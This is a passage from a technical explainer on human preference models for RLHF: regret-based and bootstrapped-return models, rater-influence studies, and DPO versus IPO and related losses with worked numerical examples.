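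Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for three rounds on labels from a reward model, and a simplified version of the algorithm that ran faster. On new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated DPO and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method. Length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark, were 40.1 for SE-POPO, 36.1 for repeated DPO and 38.2 for XPO. These gains are modest, and the method's advantage should appear mainly when rewards vary widely.

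In a separate test that bears more directly on saturation, the team ran repeated DPO in two ways, drawing both responses from the current model or drawing one from the current model and one from the original. After three rounds, the resulting models beat the original at similar rates, 91.2% and 89.4% respectively, but their average rewards differed substantially. The model trained against the original barely improved between the second and third rounds because it already won most of its comparisons, so further labels provided little new information.

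## Judging decisions by regret instead of summed reward

Replacing the logistic curve does not help if people judge clips by something other than their summed reward. Knox and colleagues kept the curve but modelled people as comparing clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available.

In one illustration, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Most people would probably choose the clip in which the agent gets closer to the goal.

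The other picture shows two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips. If it lowers the reward by 1 point, the summed-reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose the clip that ends just before the crash.

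Both predictions are wrong because the sum of the rewards leaves out how good the agent's situation is at the start and end of the clip.

### From return to regret

The value of a state, V\*, is the return an agent can expect from that state if it acts optimally from then on. When every action has a certain result, the regret of one step is

V\*(state before) − [reward + V\*(state after)].

If we add up the steps in a clip, the values of all the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

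regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

In the grid, a state five steps from the goal has a value of −5. If the agent takes two steps towards the goal, it ends three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away from the goal, it ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

The preference model is the logistic function of the difference in regret:

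P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

When the regrets are 0 and 4, the model predicts a 98% chance that a person will choose the clip that heads for the goal. In the car example, suppose the car driving at the wall can no longer avoid a crash, which carries a penalty of 10 points. That car has gone from a state worth 0 to a state worth −10, so its regret is 10. The escaping car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0, and the model predicts that people will almost always choose its clip.

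The regret model gives the same probability as the summed-reward model when two clips start in the same state, both finish the episode, and involve no chance. Their starting values then cancel and their final values are zero, so the clips differ in regret by the same amount as in partial return. Our clips A and B, with returns of 2 and 1, would still give a probability of 0.731 of choosing A. But if the clips start in different states, and the best possible return is 3 from A's start and 1 from B's, then A has a regret of 1 and B has a regret of 0, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.269.

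Chance complicates the formula. In the earlier risky-action example, the agent should prefer a safe 0 to an even chance of winning 9 points or losing 10, which is worth −0.5 on average. If it gambles and wins, the formula above gives a regret of 0 − 9 = −9, which is better than the score for the correct decision. Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by using the expected result of an action in place of the actual one:

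regret of a step = V\*(state) − Q\*(state, action),

where Q\* is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally. The gamble now has a regret of 0.5 whether it wins or loses. The quantity with the opposite sign, Q\* − V\*, is the optimal advantage of the action. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one.

### What the identifiability theorem proves

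Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, which is not guaranteed for the summed-reward model. The theorem covers any preference model in which people prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and choose evenly between clips with equal regret. It holds even if the link is not logistic, and whether people's choices are noisy or perfectly consistent.

The proof starts from the fact that regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in a clip is optimal. Optimal clips therefore tie with one another and are preferred to all others, so unlimited labels are enough to identify them. Together, these clips show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces the labels must rank the same clips highest, so it must have the same optimal policies. The learner doesn't need to be given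 the discount factor, because any change to it that alters the optimal actions also alters the labels.

In the gamble, judging by regret greatly reduces the number of labels needed to identify the better decision. If winning is worth 9 points, people who judge by regret choose the safe action over the gamble 62% of the time. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is the better decision, and they choose the safe action 38% of the time. A majority vote over 43 labels would distinguish the two cases with 95% reliability, while the same task under the summed-reward model took about 50,000 comparisons between the safe outcome and a win.

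The labels are so informative because the theorem assumes a lot about the people who provide them. People whose choices follow regret must at least be able to recognize optimal actions.

The theorem also guarantees the right policies only in the environment that the clips come from. Replacing the true reward with the optimal advantage would leave every clip's regret unchanged, so the labels fit both functions equally well. Suppose the agent learns the advantages in the grid, and somebody then builds a wall across the shortest route. The learned scores would still favour walking into the wall, whereas the original reward of −1 per step would favour going around it.

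### What the model assumes about people

Like the summed-reward model, the regret model assumes that people's choices follow the logistic curve, but it also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues expect this second assumption to be less true where people have less expertise, and compare it to the assumption in imitation learning that people can give nearly optimal demonstrations. The analogy is fair, but asking people for preferences was attractive partly because they could judge behaviour they were unable to perform.

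The remaining assumption is that people prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a bad decision with a good outcome. Under this assumption, someone who sees a person buy a lottery ticket and win would still judge the purchase a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. For people who judge by outcomes, they suggest the version of regret that includes the effects of luck.

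### The delivery study

To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van moved around a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some cells had a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that deducted 1. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best route was usually hard to work out, so the game did not fully meet the assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour.

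The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the rules with instructions and practice episodes, describing the points as dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, answer "same", or say they could not tell. After removing people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

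They measured how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. Each model used the true reward function and had one fitted parameter, a scaling factor for the rewards.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric average probability. Regret reduced the loss by 0.12 compared with guessing, and summed reward reduced it by 0.07. Regret had a clear advantage, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" counts as half a vote for each clip and has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model.

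In a separate test on pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's situation had improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. The test can't show whether they judge decisions or expected outcomes, because nothing in the game depended on chance.

Learning a reward function from regret is harder than predicting choices when the reward function is known. The values V\* and Q\* depend on the reward function, so in principle the learner has to solve the whole task again each time it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each reward feature each policy typically collects from each state. For example, if a policy crosses six cells of ordinary road and then reaches the destination,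 its value is 44 under current estimates of −1 per road cell and 50 for the destination. The algorithm then estimates V\* by taking a smooth version of the maximum over the policies' values. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, of which the delivery game had six.

The researchers first tested each model under ideal conditions, using labels that a program generated according to that model. Across 100 random versions of the game, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with or without noise. They defined near-optimal as a score above 0.9, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

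They then split the human answers into training sets of different sizes. With about 18 to 91 answers per set, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. With about 181 or more, both models always reached it, though the regret model's average return was almost always slightly higher. In this game, then, the main benefit of the regret model was that it needed fewer human answers.

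The summed-reward model also benefited from pairs that the researchers had collected solely to fix its problem with the unknown constant. Without them, it did worse than a random policy. However, the regret method took more computation, and its loss was unstable during training. Knox and colleagues left its use with deep learning to future work.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that methods based on summed reward work as well as they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The standard algorithm fits a number g to each step so that the logistic function of the difference in summed g between two segments predicts which one people choose. Developers call g a reward, but if people choose by regret, the function that fits their choices is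 the optimal advantage.

A policy that is optimal when the exact advantage is used as the reward is also optimal for the original reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the best possible return from any state is also zero. The agent can therefore take the highest-scoring action at each step without looking ahead. In the grid, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The discount factor doesn't change which action is best, because the best possible future return is zero at any discount.

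Errors in a learned advantage can cause trouble when it is used as a reward. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the learned scores could all be, say, 1.5 points too high. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that treats these scores as rewards can earn 1 point each time it steps away and back, so it will never finish the task. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will still walk to the goal, because the constant doesn't change which action is best. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on such loops, which return the agent to an earlier state. They conclude that acting directly on the advantage is simpler and better than running reinforcement learning on it.

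They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. A conversation has many turns, but the usual training method treats each response as a complete episode, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero. Suppose a chatbot asks a clarifying question that is of little use in itself but leads to a much better answer on the next turn. If raters score only the immediate benefit, the method undervalues the question. If raters score each response as a decision, including its likely consequences, the score is already an advantage, and the method is correct to pick the highest-scoring response. This would justify current practice without assuming a discount factor of zero, but whether raters judge responses this way is still an open empirical question.

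### Contrastive preference learning

In 2023, Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced contrastive preference learning, which goes straight from comparisons to a policy. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, with a strength of α. In that setting, the best policy π\* and the advantage are two forms of the same quantity:

advantage of an action = α log π\*(action given state).

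We can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with the log-probabilities of the policy being trained:

P(A over B) = σ(α × [sum of log π over the actions in A − sum of log π over the actions in B]).

Suppose α is 1 and each clip has three steps. If the policy gives each of A's actions a probability of 0.5 and each of B's actions a probability of 0.25, the clips' summed log-probabilities differ by 3 × log 2 = 2.08, and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.889. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match people's answers. This is supervised learning, without a reward function or a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach also avoids estimating new optimal values each time the learned reward changes.

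The method resembles DPO, but its formula has no reference policy, and it sums over the choices made at each step of a clip instead of treating a whole response as one choice. Because it relies on the regret model, it depends on people recognising good decisions. If raters consistently favour a poor action, training makes that action more likely, and there is no separate reward function to check for the mistake.

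### When people are wrong about the environment

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, focus on what happens when people misunderstand how the environment works. In their example, a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly compares a one-step clip, in which the robot moves to the left edge, with a two-step clip that goes another way. The person will prefer the longer clip if they think the left edge is a dead end, but the shorter one if they think a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

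Suppose the person prefers moving left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around. A learner that uses the regret model with the true layout can fit this preference only by inferring a large reward on the left, so it learns a goal the person does not have.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end),

where V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be mistaken. The learner fits both the reward and V to people's choices. In the example, it can give the left edge a high V and leave the reward where it belongs, on the treasure. It can tell the two apart because V counts only at the end of a clip. When two clips end in the same state, their V terms cancel, and the choice depends only on the rewards.

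Their main theorem relies on two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over long-run futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the futures they imagine following it. They must imagine all these futures using the same beliefs about how the agent behaves and how the environment works, and under those beliefs the starting point must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Given these axioms, some combination of reward and V fits the person's preferences between clips. In any combination that fits, the reward represents what the person wants, even if their beliefs are false.

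The following table summarises their analysis of whether unlimited data lead to a reward function that matches the person's goals when the person chooses in one way and the learner assumes another. Where the person chooses by regret, the learner is assumed to know how the environment really works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
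|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "No" in the first row comes from a simple case. An agent in a good state can stay there for a reward slightly below zero, or move for a reward of zero to a bad state, where every action gives a reward of −1. Someone who looks only at the reward in a one-step clip will slightly prefer the move. A learner that assumes regret infers from this that moving is the better decision, and sends the agent to the bad state. The bootstrapped model avoids the error because setting V to zero everywhere turns it into the summed-reward model.

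The bootstrapped return still differs from regret when clips start in different places, because it does not subtract the value of the starting state. Suppose one agent in the grid starts 10 steps from the goal and moves two steps closer, while another starts two steps from the goal and moves two steps further away. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first agent. If the value estimates are correct, their bootstrapped returns are −2 − 8 = −10 and −2 − 4 = −6, so the bootstrapped-return model predicts that 98% will choose the second. Asking people about such pairs would directly test the two models.

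Marklund and Van Roy tested their model on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state. As evidence that real people anticipate future reward, they cite the 2017 finding that learned reward functions assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. This evidence is weak, because the labels in that experiment came from a program that compared summed rewards.

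### Predicting the agent on the screen

*SP3O*, from August 2026, assumes less knowledge on the part of the annotator. Its preference model also adds an estimate of future reward to the reward in the clip, but the estimate concerns the agent that the person is watching rather than an ideal one. For a clip of L steps, the score is the discounted reward from the first L − 1 steps plus

γ^(L−1) × (expected return of the watched policy from the last step onwards + error),

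where γ is the discount factor and the error can take any value within fixed limits.

Suppose a clumsy robot reaches the top of a staircase. A perfect robot could walk down safely, so the optimal value of that state may be high, but a person who has watched this robot stumble will expect it to fall. To answer as the regret model assumes, that person would have to know what a perfect robot could do. The *SP3O* model requires only a rough guess about what this robot will do next, and the clip can help the person make it.

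The paper proves that, if the estimates are right, segments and whole trajectories give the same best direction for a small change to the watched policy. The drawback of training the policy directly on comparisons is that the method needs new answers throughout training, because the policy keeps changing.

At the longest time horizon tested in three simulated robot tasks, *SP3O* with the best of three clip lengths outperformed three other methods that don't use a reward model. The simulated annotators followed the assumed preference model and estimated future reward from what actually happened in the rest of the run. In a test on reducing toxic language, an automatic classifier compared sentences by toxicity alone. These experiments support the training method but provide no evidence about whether people predict an agent's future this way.

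### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

The proposals so far try to make the model fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead used the delivery game to test three methods of getting people to answer according to a chosen model.

The simplest method was to show people each clip's score, either its summed reward or its regret. Real projects can't do this, because they don't know the true reward, but it shows how far people can be influenced. Another method was to train people to calculate one of the scores, with practice questions and feedback. The method that took the least effort was to change only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by summed reward, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

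The researchers also trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a space-themed game with different rewards. To test the question wording further, they added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. This separated regret from the change in expected return, which includes the effects of luck. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return.

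The table shows whether each change brought people's choices closer to the intended model, and whether learning from those choices with that model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than learning from the control group's choices.

| Change | Intended model | People (changed, control) | Choices closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
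| Show the score | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train people | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No, it was worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train, then switch games | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10, 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes |
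| Reword the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword, with tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | Mixed, not significant | Mixed |

Showing people the scores and training them had clear effects within the same game, while rewording the question had a relatively small effect. Asking which path people would prefer to start with moved their answers significantly towards regret, although the question was meant to encourage a different model.

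Fatigue may explain why regret training did not carry over to the space game. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, people trained on regret averaged 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on summed reward. They also rated their own ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well. They fitted it better than the answers of people trained on summed reward fitted the summed-reward model. This is some of the strongest evidence that regret is closer to how people naturally judge clips, at least in small games whose rules they have just learned.

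The significance tests compared individual answers, but most groups had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have had a large effect. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a significance test. They also replaced participants who failed checks of attention or understanding (19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the main question experiment), so the results describe fairly careful raters.

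### Fitting the model to people, or people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that no simple model will ever match people exactly. Even a model that described people's choices perfectly might be a poor basis for learning if another model needed fewer labels or had better guarantees. On this view, designers can legitimately use an interface that leads people to choose more as the model assumes. Changing a question takes almost no work, while a more realistic preference model may need a new algorithm.

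Their results show that a closer fit to a preference model doesn't guarantee better learned behaviour. People trained to judge by summed reward followed that model more closely than the control group did, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. When people judge clips in their usual way, their answers contain information about what happens after the clip ends, and training people to ignore the future removes that information.

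People also agreed with the regret rule more often than with the summed-reward rule. After the main training experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward. Asking people to apply a rule they often think is wrong seems a poor way to find out what they want, so it makes sense to start from a model they already come close to following.

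A more basic objection is that the influence might change people's goals as well as how they express them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only the expression, and they kept the goals fixed in their experiments by telling participants what everything was worth. In a real project the goals are unknown, so nobody can check whether they have changed. But some influence is unavoidable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The question "Which path do you prefer?" also leaves raters to decide what kind of preference to report, and different raters may decide differently.

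The best question to ask raters may also depend on what they know. Asking about decision-making suits people who understand the task well. If asked which player made the better decisions, a chess beginner might mark down a brilliant sacrifice, but could still say correctly who won.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect both kinds of answer. Judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. If developers recorded which question each person had answered, they could use a different preference model for each kind of answer and fit one reward function to both.

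## Near-certain preferences and the identity mapping

Scoring clips by regret instead of return changes the input to the logistic curve, but the curve still flattens towards 0 and 1 without reaching either. If every rater picks clip A, the Bradley-Terry model can match their answers only with an infinite difference in score.

Unanimity doesn't always mean that one option is much better. Almost everyone would choose $101 over $100, though the extra dollar is worth very little. The Bradley-Terry model treats consistency as a measure of strength, so it overestimates the strength of a preference when a small advantage is easy to see.

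As a preference approaches certainty, the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs to fit it grows without bound. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can cancel the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference policy. The problem is clearest in direct preference optimization (DPO). The paper proposes an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), that keeps the difference finite.

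### Where the logistic enters DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard goal of RLHF. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that π produces. It is zero when π matches the reference policy π_ref and grows as the two move apart. The best policy is

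π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

Nothing up to this point depends on how people choose. The logistic enters only when Rafailov and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The term τ log Z cancels, leaving

P(A over B) = σ(τh), where h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

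The gap h measures how far training has shifted the odds of producing A rather than B. At h = 0 the odds are the same as in the reference policy, and at h = 5 they are 148 times higher. The loss for a vote for A is −log σ(τh), which keeps falling as h grows, so if a pair receives only votes for A, no finite gap minimises the loss.

### When the penalty stops binding

If a share p of people choose A, the best-fitting gap is log(p/(1 − p))/τ. In the running example, p is 0.731, so the gap is 10 for τ = 0.1 and 1 for τ = 1. A larger τ, which means a stronger penalty, therefore keeps the policy closer to its reference. If p is 1, the gap is infinite for every τ, and the best policy never produces B.

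Raters in real datasets agree unanimously on many more pairs than the whole population would. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Three raters will all choose A 51% of the time, and most pairs get only one rater, whose choice is always unanimous. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately will therefore treat most pairs as certain.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and a model that can set every response's probability freely. They prove that the DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the losing responses' probabilities fall to zero, provided the winning responses' probabilities stay above zero. The winners' total probability can be tiny, with almost all the rest going to responses that nobody compared. Changing τ affects how quickly training approaches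 such a policy but does not rule it out.

### Maximising the preference probability itself

Azar and colleagues replace the reward with a function Ψ of the preference probability. The policy maximises

average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) − τ × KL(π, π_ref),

where y comes from the policy in training and y′ comes from μ, the fixed policy that supplied the responses for comparison. Ψ can be any function that never decreases.

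If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). The policy being trained does not affect r(y′), so maximising this difference is the standard RLHF objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they magnify differences near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the objective as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

IPO uses the identity, Ψ(p) = p. The policy then maximises its win rate against μ, which is one way of combining many people's views (see "Cycles and divided populations: choices that one score cannot express"). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 now adds only 0.009 to Ψ(p), compared with 0.41 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Because a win rate can't exceed 1, the penalty always matters.

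The best policy has the same form as before, with each response's average win rate against μ in place of its reward. For any two responses, the gap should therefore be

h = (win rate of A − win rate of B)/τ.

Estimating every response's win rate would require another model. Azar and colleagues avoid this by training h directly on individual labels. They pull h towards 1/τ if the first response in a pair wins and towards 0 if it loses. Each vote for A counts twice, once as a win for A over B and once as a loss for B against A. Reversing the pair changes the sign of h, so the average of the two squared errors is

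½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

Every label therefore pulls the gap towards 1/(2τ) in favour of the winner. Azar and colleagues prove that over many pairs drawn from μ, this loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates.

With τ = 0.1, the target for the gap h is 5. If 99 out of 100 raters choose A, 99 labels have a target of 5 and one has a target of −5, so the best-fitting gap is their average, 4.9. The table compares this with DPO for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

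| Share choosing A | DPO gap, τ = 0.1 | DPO gap, τ = 0.4 | IPO gap, τ = 0.1 | Probability of B under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 9.0% |
| 0.99 | 46 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 0.74% |
| 0.999 | 69 | 17.3 | 4.99 | 0.68% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 5 | 0.67% |

The τ = 0.4 column makes the comparison fairer. Near an even split, log-odds rise four times as fast as probabilities, so DPO needs four times the τ to match the other method's response to a slight preference. With this larger τ, the two methods nearly agree at p = 0.731, but DPO's gap still grows without limit as p approaches 1.

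IPO's cap also has a drawback. If A is the only correct answer to a question and B is wrong, producing B 0.7% of the time may be too often. A smaller τ would reduce that figure but also weaken the penalty on every other pair, including those where one response is only slightly better.

### Tests with three or four responses

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandits, problems with a handful of possible responses and no prompt. If there are two responses, everyone prefers the same one, and the reference policy is uniform, DPO puts all its probability on the preferred response at any τ. IPO gives that response a probability of 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.622 at τ = 1 and 0.512 at τ = 10.

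Another test used three responses and compared each pair once. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. For every τ tested, DPO converged on always choosing A. IPO kept some probability on all three responses when τ was large. At τ = 1, for example, its loss is lowest when the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

The reverse problem, a response that never wins, is probably more common. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, so many of those in a dataset will appear once and lose. DPO's loss pushes the probability of such a response towards zero because of a single comparison, whereas IPO lowers it by an amount that depends on τ. But the dataset printed for this test can't show the effect. In it, A and B each beat the other once and C doesn't appear, so neither loss depends on C's score.

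In the last test, which had four responses, DPO and IPO ranked different responses first at τ = 0.1. IPO's top response is preferred to each of the others 75% of the time. DPO's is preferred to one response 99% of the time but to the other two only 25% of the time, and Azar and colleagues attribute its ranking to the extra weight that log-odds give to the 99%. That explanation fails if every pair appears equally often, because the DPO loss then ranks responses by their total wins, which puts IPO's top response first. The result must therefore depend on something else, such as uneven sampling.

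### Other ways to limit the gap

Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF is partly protected from this problem because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly. Penalties on large network weights, like the one in the 2017 system, keep the learned rewards finite. DPO loses this protection when it drops the reward model.

Fisch and colleagues reintroduce the reward model, training it first on the comparisons with whatever limits the developer wants. They then use a squared loss to make τh match the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. The target can therefore vary between pairs, whereas IPO gives every label the same target. To allow for errors in the reward model, they can also train against several plausible reward models and maximise the worst-case improvement. This performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and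 significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

Soft labels also keep the gap finite. The earlier smoothed label of 0.95 limits the difference in reward to 2.94. At τ = 0.1, this limits the gap to 29, which is still about six times IPO's limit.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Knowing when to stop is difficult because neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a good guide to summary quality. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other two methods and deteriorated less.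 The largest IPO model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no deterioration.

IPO's finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach the target exactly and still be more likely to produce the rejected response. At τ = 0.1, this happens whenever the reference policy makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. For two 200-token responses, an average difference in log-probability of about 0.025 per token is enough to reach that ratio.

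*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either probability moves. If both responses became a thousand times less likely, the loss would stay the same.

### A link and a loss are different things

IPO's squared loss sets the penalty for each label during training. It is not a new theory of how people choose, which is what a link describes.

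In DPO the two are closely related, because the logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. Minimising it finds the policy that makes the observed choices most likely. For a loss f(z) to have this meaning, exp(−f(z)) and exp(−f(−z)) must be the probabilities of the two possible choices, so they must add up to 1 at every z. The logistic loss meets this condition. The squared loss, (z − 1)², and SLiC's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), do not, so neither is the negative log-likelihood of any choice model. At z = 0 the sum is 0.74 for both losses, and at z = 1 it is 1.02 for the squared loss and 1.14 for the hinge loss.

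*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats all three methods as one family. Each applies a function f to z = ch, where h is the policy's gap and c sets the strength of the penalty (c is τ in DPO and 2τ in IPO). The paper takes more candidates for f from research on classification, including the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(z))². The table shows which z minimises the average loss when a share p of people choose A.

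| Loss | Best-fitting z | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 4.6 | Infinite |
| Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 4.6 | Infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if p is above ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Savage loss has the same best fit as the logistic loss, so it keeps the logistic link. But it never exceeds 1, so one surprising label adds much less loss. The squared loss's best fit rearranges to p = ½(1 + z), the linear link. A vote for B at z = 1 has a squared loss of only 4, but its loss under the linear link's own likelihood would be infinite. The hinge loss's best fit depends on which response the majority prefers, but not on the size of the majority.

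*DPO Unchained* (2025) proves more generally that any valid pair of reward and loss functions in a DPO-style method is compatible with any of the human choice models the paper covers. How well DPO performs, alone or against IPO, is therefore poor evidence of whether people follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Papers differ in what they apply Ψ to. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, apply it to the policy's gap and describe the logistic, squared and hinge losses as choices of Ψ. Azar and colleagues apply it to the preference probability. In their framework, the squared loss is a way of training towards the goal that the identity mapping defines.

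### What the losses share

Tang and colleagues show that, close to the reference policy, every smooth loss in the family behaves like the squared one. For small h,

f(ch) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)ch + ½f″(0)c²h².

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term lowers the loss as the gap in favour of the preferred response grows. The last term pulls the gap back towards zero. The strength of this pull relative to the middle term's push depends on c × f″(0)/|f′(0)|, which is c/2 for the logistic loss and c for the squared loss. For a given τ, c is also twice as large in IPO as in DPO, so IPO's relative pull is four times as strong, which matches the factor of four in the earlier table.

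The logistic loss keeps widening the gap as it grows, but more and more weakly. The hinge loss stops widening it at z = 1, and the squared loss narrows it again if it goes past that point.

This applies only to responses in the dataset, so a policy can keep a small gap on the recorded pairs while changing a great deal elsewhere. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF instead acts on whatever the policy currently produces. In a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that the two measures of distance moved together when c was large but not when it was small.

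They also compared the losses on that task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were similar in height and distance. The squared loss did best with c around 1 and the logistic loss with c around 10, and choosing the right strength mattered more than choosing the loss.

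### IPO and DPO on language models

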